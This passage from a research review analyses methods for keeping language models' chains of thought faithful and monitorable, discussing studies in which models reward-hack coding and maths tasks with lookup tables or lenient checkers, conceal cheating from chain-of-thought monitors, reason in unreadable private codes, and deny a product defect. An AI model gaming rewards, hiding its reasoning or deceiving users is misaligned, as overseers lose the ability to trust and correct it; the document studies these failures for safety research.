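The measure of disclosure here is weak. A chain counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hint's value. When the hint is right, any chain that works out the correct answer contains that value. When the hint is wrong and the model follows it, a chain that states its final answer also contains it. A higher rate therefore shows that the chains more often included the model's answer, but not that they identified the hint as its source.

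Jia and colleagues went further by changing the guessed number, either in the prompt or in the chain, and measuring how far each change shifted the answer distribution. They combined the two shifts into one score:

score = (shift from chain − shift from prompt) / (shift from chain + shift from prompt)

If editing the chain shifts the answer by 0.6 nats and editing the prompt shifts it by 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the prompt has more influence. The researchers tried flipping the number's sign, doubling it and replacing it with a random number.

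Under ordinary training, the score became steadily more negative. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, it stayed near or above zero for all three kinds of edit, while FACT improved it less consistently. The number written in the chain therefore influenced the answer. But a score near zero means the prompt had about as much influence as the chain, so the model was still using the direct route from question to answer. The test also cannot distinguish a model that discloses its reasoning in the chain from one that copies its answer from the end of the chain, because both would respond to the edit in the same way.

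The metrics that need no hint also improved. All four interventions lowered the outside model's entropy, though answer copying would lower it too. They also reduced the prompt share and raised the chain share, and CoT Gradient improved both shares most clearly. In most cases, the direct effect also distinguished the interventions from ordinary training.

### Code repair

In the second experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters received buggy programs along with tests that the corrected program had to pass. The reward depended only on these visible tests, so a model could either repair the program or cheat by writing a lookup table that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked.

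The 4-billion-parameter model learned to cheat under every method. Its pass rate on visible tests soon approached 100 percent, while its accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at about 32 percent and lookup tables became more common. This is unsurprising because the interventions do not change the reward, and a lookup table receives the same reward as a genuine repair.

With ordinary training or the gradient mask, the model almost never revealed the lookup table in its reasoning. It did so substantially more often with CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, and CoT Gradient was the most stable during training. The 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

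It is unclear why the gradient mask failed. Not reinforcing the direct route may be too weak an intervention, since ordinary training had presumably left that route working and the mask neither removes nor disrupts it. The two methods that make the prompt unavailable or unreliable during the update both worked, as did CoT Gradient, which lets the answer change the weights only through the chain.

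For this task, disclosure meant that the lookup code appeared in the reasoning. In one published example, the model is asked to write a program that checks whether a small grid occurs inside a larger one, and is told not to hardcode the test inputs. After ordinary training, the model repeats a list of edge cases in its reasoning and recommends a general search through the grid, but its final program is a lookup table. After CoT Gradient, the model also begins its reasoning with generic remarks about edge cases. It then introduces a corrected version and writes out the lookup table, which it repeats in the answer.

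The second chain is much more useful to a monitor because it shows what the program will do. But in it the model calls the cheat a correction and never says that it is cheating or why. This is closer to copying the answer into the reasoning than to explaining the choice. Jia and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each chain explicitly revealed the shortcut, and with CoT Gradient, nearly all the chains for cheating solutions did. This rules out an error in the pattern matching, but writing out the table could satisfy the judge too.

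An overseer could also find this cheat without the chain, since the final program contains the lookup table. The result would matter more for behaviour that the output does not reveal, such as a decision to give a poor answer on purpose. An early draft of the output in the chain would not be enough to reveal such a decision.

The metrics were broadly consistent with the disclosure rates, but different methods scored best on different metrics. CoT Gradient had the lowest entropy and the most stable disclosure, while the update mask and FACT had the highest chain shares. A developer who chose a method by chain share alone would have missed CoT Gradient, whose chains disclosed the cheat most reliably.

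### Wrong hints that the model had not trained on

In the first two experiments, the models had the same shortcut available in training and testing. The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to an unfamiliar shortcut. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints on DAPO-Math, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems.

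They compared only ordinary training and CoT Gradient, because they found both masks infeasible at this scale. Standard attention software saves memory by never storing the full table of attention scores, but the masks need access to individual scores, so their overhead grows with the square of the text's length. The combined limit on prompt and response was 11,024 tokens here, compared with 2,816 in the code experiment, which allows about fifteen times as many pairs of positions. Both masks had worked on the 12-billion-parameter model in that experiment, so text length was probably a bigger obstacle than model size. This makes the masks less promising for reasoning models, whose chains are often longer still. CoT Gradient works with the standard software, and its overhead grows only in proportion to length.

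On problems without hints, CoT Gradient was as accurate as ordinary training throughout. The two models also followed wrong hints at similar rates. But when the model trained the ordinary way followed a hint, its chains disclosed the hint less and less often as training went on. Under CoT Gradient, explicit disclosure in such cases held steady, and implicit disclosure levelled off at around 0.9.

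The 0.9 figure probably overstates what an overseer would learn. In the arithmetic experiment, an implicit mention required only that the hint's value appear in the chain. If the same rule applied here, a chain that followed a wrong hint would count as mentioning it just by stating its final answer. The explicit rate is the better guide, and it supports the more modest conclusion that CoT Gradient preserved a habit of acknowledging hints, which ordinary training weakened.

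Two models can also follow hints at similar rates even when the hints influence them differently. *ProvenAI* (2026), which measures how much each retrieved document affects a model's answer, shows that when a model nearly always outputs its top choice, a changed answer implies a KL divergence of at least about half a nat. But the distribution can also shift without changing the top choice. A hint might raise the probability of a wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.40 in one model and leave it unchanged in the other, and neither model would count as following the hint.

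CoT Gradient also did better here on the outside model's entropy and the gradient shares, including among the cases where the model followed the hint. The model never trained on hints, so it cannot have learned a special rule for reporting them. This makes the third experiment the best evidence that the method changes how the model uses its text in general. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of hint.

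In all three experiments, the model's silence about shortcuts was a by-product of ordinary training, and the interventions did not have to overcome any reward for concealment. Singhal and Kumar created a harder case in *Believe it or Not*, using GRPO to train the same 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to exploit hints silently while making up plausible reasoning. It answered 98 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly with hints and 38 percent without, and its reasoning never mentioned a hint. Jia and colleagues did not test whether their interventions would keep a model's reasoning transparent when training rewards concealment.

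## Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer predictable

A model rewarded in training for getting its chains of thought past a monitor can learn to keep cheating but stop mentioning it. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces this on open models. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested an additional reward meant to prevent it. The reward favours chains of thought that make the model's own answer easy to predict, and it doesn't require labels identifying which answers are cheats.

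### What a monitor can gain from the chain

The monitor reads the prompt P and the chain C, and predicts some property Y of the answer A, such as whether a program is a lookup table. Let δ be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads both texts, minus that of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √( 2 · I(Y;C|P) )

I(Y;C|P) is the information the chain adds about the property for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is 0.02 nats, reading the chain can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

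The proof starts with the probability that a monitor's best guess is right, which is the largest probability in its prediction. Reading the chain can raise that probability by no more than the total absolute change in all the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this change to the square root of twice a KL divergence whose average is the mutual information. The bound can be tightened. Since probabilities sum to 1, the largest can rise by at most half the total absolute change, which gives δ ≤ √( I(Y;C|P) / 2 ), or 10 points in the example.

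A reliable monitor needs much more information than a mediocre one. If a yes-or-no property is equally likely to be true or false given the prompt, predicting it with 70 percent accuracy requires at least 0.08 nats of information, 90 percent requires 0.37 and 99 percent requires 0.64. The maximum possible is 0.69 nats.

Developers seldom know in advance which property will matter, so Anwar and colleagues reward I(A;C|P), the information the chain adds about the whole answer. Because Y depends only on the prompt and the answer,

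I(A;C|P) = I(Y;C|P) + I(A;C|Y,P)

The last term covers everything else about the answer. A chain that determines a program's variable names but never mentions its lookup table makes the left-hand side, I(A;C|P), positive, yet gives a monitor no useful information. A positive I(A;C|P) is therefore necessary for the chain to help a monitor, but not sufficient. Anwar and colleagues also prove that if training only adds content to chains, the best possible prediction gets no worse for any property and improves for at least one, but the reward doesn't prevent training from also removing content.

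This analysis leaves out properties such as why a model gave its answer, which matter a great deal to overseers. A model might choose option B because of a professor's remark or for some other reason, and the prompt and answer can be the same in both cases. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their framework applies to properties of the computation or of the model itself.

Real monitors are also less accurate than the best possible one, and the paper separates two errors that contribute to this. A monitor in effect predicts which answer will follow the chain and then judges that answer. The information gap is the average KL divergence from the model's true answer distribution to the monitor's prediction of it. The elicitation error is the corresponding divergence between the correct judgement of an answer and the monitor's. The monitor's accuracy is at most √( 2 · (information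 gap + elicitation error) ) below the best possible.

A monitor that cannot follow the chain has a large information gap. A monitor that predicts the lookup table but accepts the justification given for it makes an elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be the main problem with current models. A model that monitors its own chains has no information gap, because it predicts its own answers exactly, but it can still misjudge those answers.

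### How the reward differs from an agreement term

An agreement term lowers I(P;A|C), which is what the prompt adds for someone who has read the chain. Anwar and colleagues' reward raises a quantity that is easy to confuse with it, which is what the chain adds for someone who has read the prompt:

I(A;C|P) = H(A|P) − H(A|P,C)

Suppose the professor favours B in half of all exam prompts and D in the other half. In its chain, the model writes at random either that it will follow the professor or that it will do the opposite, and its answer always matches what it wrote. Anyone who knows the prompt can work out the answer from the chain, so I(A;C|P) is ln 2, the highest possible value for two options. Someone who sees only the chain can't tell whether the answer is B or D, so I(P;A|C) is also ln 2, the worst possible value for an agreement term. An overseer who reads both the prompt and the chain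 knows how the professor's remark affected the answer, so the reward is the better measure here.

The agreement term does better on a problem that the model always gets right. Suppose the chain works out in full that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more than the smallest. Given the chain, the prompt adds no information about the answer, so I(P;A|C) is zero. But the model always gives the same answer to this prompt, so I(A;C|P) is also zero, and the reward gives no credit for the explanation.

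I(A;C|P) is also the average KL divergence between p(A|P,C) and p(A|P). This is Jia and colleagues' chain effect, except that p(A|P) here averages over the chains the model might have written instead of hiding the chain with a mask, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs that masking creates. The reward therefore trains for necessity more than for completeness. Jia and colleagues found that their version ranked two models in the wrong order for disclosure, which is a reason for caution about this reward.

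### Scoring a chain against fifteen others

GRPO already samples a group of responses to each prompt, 16 in these experiments. The reward reuses them. For an answer aᵢ that the model gave after chain cᵢ,

scoreᵢ = ln π(aᵢ | cᵢ, P) − ln( average of π(aᵢ | cₖ, P) over all 16 chains cₖ )

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other 15, the average is (0.9 + 1.5)/16 = 0.15. The score is ln(0.9/0.15) = ln 6, or about 1.79 nats. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after each of the 16 chains, the score is zero, because the choice of chain made no difference. The score cannot exceed ln 16, or about 2.77, and its expected value is a lower bound on the true mutual information.

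The training program divides the score by the answer's length in tokens, multiplies the result by a constant a, and caps it at b. It then adds this to the other rewards for the whole response. The reward directly affects which chains the model learns to write, unlike an agreement term applied to a finished chain.

The reported values are more useful for comparing runs than for measuring amounts of information. Before the division by length, the score cannot be negative on average, because for any fixed set of chains it averages to a KL divergence. But the reported averages are −0.116 and −0.160 in two of the mathematics conditions below. Dividing by length could cause this, and so could the sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, if the program computed the probabilities at a different temperature.

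### Three tasks with a loophole

Each of the main experiments has a flaw in its task reward that a model can exploit:

- In MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the model sees two tests and earns the reward by passing them. A third, hidden test exposes programs that only handle the visible cases. Some initial fine-tuning on such programs made sure that the model would try them.
- In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepts the correct answer or any negative number. The system prompt hints that negative answers earn more.
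- In Lean4, the model translates a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It earns the reward if the translation compiles, so a trivial statement such as "True" is enough. A language model separately judges whether the translation is faithful.

The trained models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Another copy of Qwen2.5-7B was the monitor and read the prompt and chain but not the answer. The monitor reward is higher when the monitor detects no cheating, so it encourages the model to look honest. For comparison, Anwar and colleagues also trained with an oracle reward, which uses true labels to reward chains that lead the monitor to the right verdict.

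In the table, "predictability" stands for the mutual-information reward. Coverage is GPT-5.4-mini's rating, from 0 to 4, of how completely the chain of thought gives the reasoning behind the answer. All other figures are percentages. The Lean4 results are averages over two training runs, and the other results are averages over three.

| Task | Rewards | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Genuine success | Coverage |
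|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task | 92.5 | 95.7 | 3.3 | 0.81 |
| MBPP | Task + monitor | 28.5 | 72.0 | 25.4 | 1.67 |
| MBPP | Task + monitor + predictability | 88.9 | 11.9 | 71.2 | 2.60 |
| MBPP | Task + monitor + oracle | 94.4 | 5.5 | 79.3 | – |
| BigMath | Task | 31.9 | 99.1 | 0.6 | 2.13 |
| BigMath | Task + monitor | 6.4 | 96.9 | 1.4 | 3.27 |
| BigMath | Task + monitor + predictability | 94.3 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 3.33 |
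| BigMath | Task + monitor + oracle | 94.4 | 0.7 | 25.6 | – |
| Lean4 | Task | 16.0 | 85.1 | 13.6 | 0.98 |
| Lean4 | Task + monitor | 0.8 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Lean4 | Task + monitor + predictability | 51.2 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 2.47 |
| Lean4 | Task + monitor + oracle | 80.8 | 6.3 | 31.9 | – |

With the task reward alone, the model cheated on nearly every MBPP exercise, and its chains showed this openly. But on BigMath and Lean4, its chains came to read like honest attempts, although nothing in training rewarded hiding the cheating. The same happened with Gemma-4-12B on Lean4, where cheating rose from 5.6 to 83.2 percent over training and the monitor's accuracy fell from 73.5 to 17.1 percent. Leaving the chain alone during training is evidently not enough to keep it informative, which fits what Jia and colleagues saw with ordinary training. Adding the monitor reward made the problem worse on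 all three tasks.

The predictability reward greatly reduced cheating in every setting. The monitor's accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on how common cheating is. After training with the monitor reward on MBPP, a monitor that never flagged cheating would have been right 28.0 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent for the real one. With the predictability reward added, those figures rose to 88.1 and 88.9 percent. On BigMath, a monitor that never flagged cheating would have been more accurate than the real one, at 98.7 percent versus 94.3, and the same was true on Lean4, at 74.3 percent versus 51.2. These comparisons assume that the paper's cheating rates and monitor accuracies use the same definition of cheating. The real monitor did catch some cheating, and the paper prints an example, but its accuracy rose almost entirely because there was less cheating to miss.

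### Why cheating became rarer

A model that solves the task honestly and explains its solution in its chain of thought can earn all three rewards. If it cheats, it loses the monitor reward when the chain reveals the cheating, and it should lose the predictability reward when the chain is generic. The intended result is that honesty earns the most reward on tasks the model can solve.

The reward may also have penalized lookup-table cheats for being uniform, whether or not the chains disclosed them, and this may matter just as much. A lookup table copies its contents from the tests in the prompt, so 16 sampled tables are probably much alike. Each one is then about as predictable from the other chains as from its own, and its score is near zero however openly its chain describes it. The MBPP models trained on the task reward alone fit this account, since their chains openly described the cheat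 and their average score was 0.002. Models trained directly on genuine success scored 0.015.

The other tasks show the same pattern. On BigMath, training on genuine success gave a higher score than cheating (−0.011 against −0.116), and the predictability reward almost eliminated cheating. On Lean4, the models that mostly cheated and the models trained on genuine success both scored 0.019, and about a quarter of answers were still cheats after training with the reward. Three tasks are too few to establish the rule, but the reward can't be relied on to deter a cheat that varies as much from sample to sample as honest work does.

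The coverage ratings, which are somewhat independent of the results above, rose with the reward on every task. But a high rating can be misleading. On BigMath, the chains of thought trained to get past the monitor had a coverage rating of 3.27, almost as high as with the predictability reward, even though 96.9 percent of the answers were cheats.

Training with the predictability reward gave success rates between 5 and 11 points lower than training directly on genuine success, which reached 78.3 percent on MBPP, 23.6 percent on BigMath and 34.1 percent on Lean4. The comparison is a little unfair, since the method is meant for cases where no one can easily measure genuine success.

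For the same reason, the need for tuning is a more serious problem. On MBPP, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept cheating when the cap b was too low, and when b was too high, it often wrote no usable code and earned the reward with degenerate text. A distilled DeepSeek model needed a larger multiplier a because its scores were almost a hundred times smaller. Anwar and colleagues could see which settings worked because they had hidden tests, but a developer without such tests would have to choose a and b without knowing how often the model cheats.

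A better monitor also solves part of the problem without the predictability reward. With Llama-3.1-8B as the BigMath monitor and a prompt that explained the loophole, the model learned to solve problems honestly in two of three runs that used only the task and monitor rewards. In the third, the model went back to cheating on nearly every problem, and the monitor failed to detect it. The predictability reward kept cheating near zero in this setting too.

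### Copied answers

The simplest way to make an answer predictable is to write it in the chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues checked whether models did this by comparing models trained with the predictability reward to models trained on genuine success. On MBPP, no chain contained the complete answer under either reward. On BigMath, most chains contained it under both rewards, since a derivation normally ends with its result. On Lean4, with the predictability reward, the share of chains containing the complete answer rose from 0 to 53.0 percent, and the share with at least five consecutive tokens in common with the answer rose from 7.7 to 90.3 percent.

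They then deleted the copied passages and ran the monitor again. Its accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on any task, so copying does not explain the monitor's accuracy. But the paper does not report the predictability score after the deletions, so it does not show how much copying raised that score, which is what matters for a training reward. On Lean4, the score tripled from 0.019 to 0.059, and copying could account for much of the increase. The monitor was right only about half the time on that task, with or without the copies.

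Anwar and colleagues interpret the Lean4 copies as drafts. The copied passage typically starts 58 percent of the way through the chain and ends at 78 percent, with other text before and after it. The model also corrected itself more often than under the other rewards, but only in 4.8 percent of responses. In the rest, it may have drafted the statement once and repeated it. Like the lookup tables in the chains of Jia and colleagues' models, such a draft can show that the model cheated but not why.

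### Telling the model how its grader works

These models had no information about the reward and might have failed to discover how to exploit it. Anwar and colleagues therefore trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, on GPQA science questions with three prompts. The first was a standard prompt. In the second, they told the model that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and in the third, they described the estimator and how to exploit it.

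| Reward | Prompt | Task accuracy | Predictability score | Chains with two or more answer copies | Judged deliberate gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Standard | 81.6% | 0.0509 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Predictability | States the aim | 91.3% | 0.0642 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Predictability | Explains the estimator | 90.0% | 0.0578 | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| Task | Standard | 91.4% | 0.0389 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
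| Task | Explains the estimator | 89.8% | 0.0414 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the reward could be gamed in principle, but current models do not seem to do so. They point to the low rate of deliberate gaming and say the prompts made no meaningful difference to the average score.

The table is less reassuring than that. Stating the aim raised the score by 0.0133, more than the 0.0120 gained by switching from the task reward to the predictability reward under the standard prompt. Coverage fell at the same time, from 3.81 to 3.52, so the chains with the highest score were the least complete. The copying also depended on the reward. Under the prompt that explains the estimator, repeated copies appeared in 26.0 percent of chains with the predictability reward and 2.0 percent with the task reward. The prompt that produced the most copying was not tested with the task reward.

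The rate of deliberate gaming is weak evidence because the judge had to recognize intent from the response. In one case, the model wrote in its chain of thought that a matching answer would score highly. But a model that has learned to repeat its answer might not write this, and whether chains of thought reveal what drives the output is the question under study.

Anwar and colleagues also argue that comparing chains removes the incentive to copy, since repeating an answer adds nothing to the score if the other chains predict the same answer. That is correct when the samples agree, but copying does raise the score when the model is unsure and its samples disagree. Suppose eight of the 16 answers are B and eight are D, and each chain gives its own answer a probability of 0.75. The average probability for either answer is 0.5, so the score is ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats. If every chain also states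 its answer and the probability rises to 1, the score becomes ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

A separate concern is that the model was less accurate with the predictability reward than with the task reward, scoring 81.6 percent versus 91.4 percent under the standard prompt. One possible reason is that the predictability run seems to have had no reward for correctness. Another is that the estimator rewards variation in the model's answers, since a model that always gives the same correct answer scores zero. Spreading its answers over several options, each with its own supporting chain, would raise the model's score but lower its accuracy.

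Anwar and colleagues checked for this with Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the texts in a set are to each other, and found nearly the same values under all three prompts. But they report it only for the runs with the predictability reward, omitting the comparison with the task reward that could explain the ten-point difference. The run with the highest predictability score also reached 91.3 percent accuracy, which is evidence against a simple trade-off between predictability and accuracy. The paper does not explain why the standard prompt did so much worse.

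### Reasoning that only the model can read

In the fourth task, the rewards directly conflicted. Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters solved simple equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and the monitor predicted from the chain of thought whether the answer would be right. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another when the monitor predicted a wrong one.

With only the reward for correct answers, the 3-billion-parameter model solved nearly all the equations, and the monitor could follow its chains. When Anwar and colleagues added the reward for misleading the monitor, the monitor rejected almost every chain, while the model still solved almost 60 percent of the equations. With the predictability reward as well, five runs ended in three different ways:

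- In one run, the model stopped misleading the monitor. It solved almost every equation, and the monitor rejected almost none of its chains.
- In three runs, the model partly succeeded at both, with slightly more correct answers and slightly fewer rejections than without the predictability reward.
- In one run, the model wrote reasoning that the monitor could not read. The monitor rejected nearly all of it, the predictability score was by far the highest of any run, and few of the answers were correct.

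These counts are weak evidence of how often each outcome would occur, because Anwar and colleagues kept only runs that followed the required format, and the monitor in the last run had different instructions from the one in the other four. The low accuracy in that run suggests that a model of this size cannot do much useful work in a private code.

Results for the 7-billion-parameter model depended heavily on the monitor's instructions. With the original instructions, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80 percent of reasoning chains after training with the predictability reward. With the revised instructions, it wrongly rejected 90 percent without that reward and very few with it.

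The formula should give the unreadable run a high score, because its probabilities come from the model that wrote the chain. The score therefore measures what that model can get from the text. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other 15, the score is 1.79 nats, whether the chains are in plain English or a private code. An outside reader that could not decode the text might give the answer 0.1 after all 16 chains, and the score would then be zero. In the paper's theory, using the model to score its own chains sets the information gap to zero by definition, but the gap that matters for oversight is the overseer's.

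Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn this difference between readers into a measure. They compare how much a text helps a reader who may know the code with how much it helps a similarly capable reader who does not:

steganographic gap = gain for the first reader − gain for the second reader

Suppose a chain of reasoning raises the accuracy of the model that wrote it from 40 to 90 percent and an outside model's from 40 to 60 percent. The first model gains 50 points and the second gains 20, so the gap is 30 points, or three fifths of the first model's gain. Measuring the gap doesn't require a comparison sample of text known to contain no hidden information. But unless the two models are about equally capable, the gap is ambiguous in the same way as the results of Viteri and colleagues' transfer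 tests.

### Changing the reader

Anwar and colleagues suggest that the monitor or another model could compute the probabilities in the score. In an earlier version of the paper, they list the incentive to use private codes as one of the method's three main challenges. They leave computing the probabilities with the monitor or another model to future work, and they expect it to make estimation and optimization harder.

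Using an outside model to predict the answer from the reasoning would remove the reward for reasoning in a code that model cannot read, along with some of the reward for sound steps it cannot follow. It would probably increase the reward for stating the answer in the reasoning, because a stated answer is the easiest thing for a weaker model to use. The next family of methods uses outside models to simulate the original model's answers to edited questions.

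*Beyond Correctness* (2026) already uses a second model as the reader during training. It cuts each chain of reasoning at a random point between 30 and 90 percent of its length and gives a reward if the second model can continue from there to the correct answer. The cut removes answers stated at the end. But the reward does not depend on the answer the first model gave. A BigMath chain that solves the problem properly could earn the full reward even if the model then outputs −50, which is the mismatch an overseer would most want to penalize.

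Another remedy keeps the model as its own reader but limits how much that reader can change. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use the predictability score in a separate stage after ordinary training, with no task or monitor reward. They limit how far the model's answers, given a prompt and a chain, can move from those of the starting model. They measure this movement with χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL does. The constraint discourages the model from inventing a code, because doing so would change which answers follow from a given text. Like Viteri and colleagues' KL penalty, however, it would also help preserve any concealment already present in the starting model.

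The method applies the gradient from the predictability score only to the chain's tokens and the gradient from the constraint only to the answer's tokens. It also caps the scores within each group of samples so that training concentrates on the least informative chains.

The follow-up reports the share of cheats the monitor caught, which can't be determined from the monitor accuracy in the first paper. It starts from a Qwen model that had learned to hide its cheating on MBPP, so that the monitor flagged only 1.4 percent of cheats. Training on the predictability score without the constraint raised this to 54.5 percent, but the monitor then also flagged 20.1 percent of the responses that were not cheats. With the constraint, it flagged 37.4 percent of cheats and 3.9 percent of the other responses. When the model was instead rewarded only for longer chains, which reached about the same final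 length, the monitor flagged 3.9 percent of cheats. This is better evidence than anything in the first paper that training on the score puts information into the chain that a separate model can use, although the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of cheats with the constraint.

Gains were smaller where monitorability had fallen less. Training GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains lowered its average monitorability on GPQA, as rated by a language model, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new stage recovered 56 percent of that loss and kept 80 percent of the savings in length. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered 24 percent of the loss.

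*Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes two ways for the score to rise. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its chain of thought now shows the behaviour. In replacement, the model changes both its behaviour and its chain of thought. The objective rewards both equally, and some of its most striking results look like replacement. In the earlier version of the first paper, Anwar and colleagues trained a customer-support model that denied a product defect in 75.7 percent of responses and kept the matter out of its reasoning. After training on the score with a constraint, the model disclosed the defect every time, so the monitor had no deception left to detect, and its accuracy rose from 72.8 to 100 percent.

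In another experiment from that version, training cut the share of harmful or deceptive requests that Qwen3-32B carried out from 34.2 percent to between 5.3 and 11.5 percent, although no part of the reward concerned refusal. The share of chains that mentioned being in a test rose from 11.8 to 28.1 percent with a strong constraint and fell to 7.2 percent with a weak one. Anwar and colleagues could not determine whether training had changed how often the model recognized a test or only how often it said so.

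## Training on edited reasoning and edited questions

Agreement terms and predictability scores measure a model on unedited questions. On these questions, a model that works out its answer in the chain can look the same as one that picks its answer first and then writes a chain to support it, so agreement cannot show that the text caused the answer. The two models behave differently only when the chain does not fit the question, which rarely happens in ordinary use.

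Some counterfactual training methods edit the model's reasoning and reward the model when its answer changes. This trains for necessity, meaning that the answer depends on the reasoning. Other methods edit the question and reward reasoning from which a reader can predict the model's answer to the edited question.

### Swapping chains between questions

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured the two routes from question to answer by swapping chains between similar questions. One question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and its partner asks the same about Neptune. They define

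indirect effect = accuracy(question, own chain) − accuracy(question, partner's chain)

direct effect = accuracy(question, own chain) − accuracy(partner question, original chain)

A large indirect effect means the model relies on the chain, and a large direct effect means it relies on the question. On the GSM8K word problems, swapping the chain lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56.3 points, and swapping the question lowered it by 1.0. For GPT-4, the stronger model, the drops were 21.0 and 30.0 points, respectively.

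FRODO, the training method in the same paper, uses one small language model to write the chain and another to answer from the question and the chain. A larger model supplies a correct chain and an altered chain for each question, and the writer learns to prefer the correct one. The answering model minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

- −ln P(right answer | question, correct chain)
- −ln P(altered answer | question, altered chain)
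- max(0, 1 − gap), where the gap is the right answer's score after the correct chain minus its score after the altered chain

The third loss has the opposite sign in the paper's formula, which would train the model to rely more on the altered chain. The version above matches the paper's description in words.

The second loss trains the model to give the specific answer that should follow from the altered chain, not just a different answer. On yes-or-no questions, though, only one different answer is possible.

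Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, FRODO raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points and robustness by 4.5 percent. Robustness was measured by how the model's answers respond to altered reasoning chains. These gains are modest, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

### Breaking a single step

*Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) describes Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), which makes much smaller edits. A small editor network changes one to three elements of the model's chain, such as a plus sign or a name that links two documents, and a verifier checks that the edit made a valid chain invalid. If it did, the training loss is the task loss minus λ times the KL divergence between the answers after the intact and the broken chain, the same form as in Causal Consistency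 Regularization. Akter et al. measured success by the share of correctly answered questions on which a broken chain changes the answer. For Llama-2-13B on GSM8K, this share rose from 22.4 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 85.1 percent with CSR, while accuracy fell from 81.3 to 80.5 percent. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the share rose from 28.7 to 67.3 percent. Training took 8.7 percent more computation.

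This loss has no lower limit because KL is unbounded. Suppose the model gives its original answer a probability of 95 percent after the intact chain, and λ is 0.5, the value Akter and colleagues found best. Lowering that answer's probability after the broken chain from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces the loss by about 1.09. Raising its probability after the intact chain from 95 to 100 percent would reduce the task loss by only 0.05. Akter and colleagues report similar results with total variation and JS divergence, which are bounded and seem safer.

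Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, describe a method they first published as FRIT. It replaces a whole reasoning step with an irrelevant fact from the same domain, rewritten in the style of the original. The model then continues from there, and the step's score is

score = ln p(original answer | question, original chain) − ln p(original answer | question, altered chain)

The model trains on altered chains with scores between 0.5 and 8. The loss applies only to the text after the replaced step, so the model does not learn to write irrelevant facts. For examples above a certain score, the program also appends the correct answer to preserve accuracy.

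Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on GSM8K from 0.58 to 1.33 nats. Replacing a step typically made the original answer 3.8 times less likely after training, up from 1.8 times before. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50 to 41 percent, well outside the margins of error Swaroop and colleagues give, although they report no significant change in accuracy. Mistral-7B's accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 77 to 84 percent.

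Training on the appended answers works against the rest of the objective, because it can teach the model to answer correctly after reasoning that leads to a different answer. Without any training on answers, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K reached 3.14, but its accuracy was only 39.2 percent.

### Reacting to damage

Every edit that CSR's verifier accepts makes the chain invalid. A model could therefore satisfy the loss without using intact chains, by checking each chain for errors and moving away from its answer whenever it finds one.

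Akter and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest version of this, in which the model learns to react to particular symbols. They rate training on fixed swaps, such as plus for minus, as vulnerable to gaming, yet a model trained that way scored 71.3 percent on their measure, so a high score is weak evidence by itself. The learned editor makes the edits less predictable, and 64 to 76 percent of answers also changed after kinds of edits not used in training. But the editor is rewarded partly for edits that change the answer a lot, which the model already responds to. An editor that looked for broken steps the model ignores would be a harder test.

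In one published example, an edited step reads "20 + 8 = 12". The ordinary model still answers 12, while the CSR model answers 28. This is better than an arbitrary change because 28 is the result of the edited operation. But 28 is the wrong answer to the question, which is still in the model's input.

A careful reasoner should sometimes keep its answer even when a step in its reasoning is changed. Swaroop and colleagues illustrate their method with a question that explains that happy hardcore is energetic dance music and that funerals are sombre and do not usually involve dancing, then asks whether it would be unusual to play the music at a funeral. Before training, the model's answer stayed the same whichever step of the chain was replaced. After training, replacing one step made the correct answer about 20 times less likely, so a probability near 1 would fall to around 5 percent. Swaroop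 and colleagues take this as a sign that each step now matters. It also means that one stray sentence can make the model miss an answer that the question nearly states.

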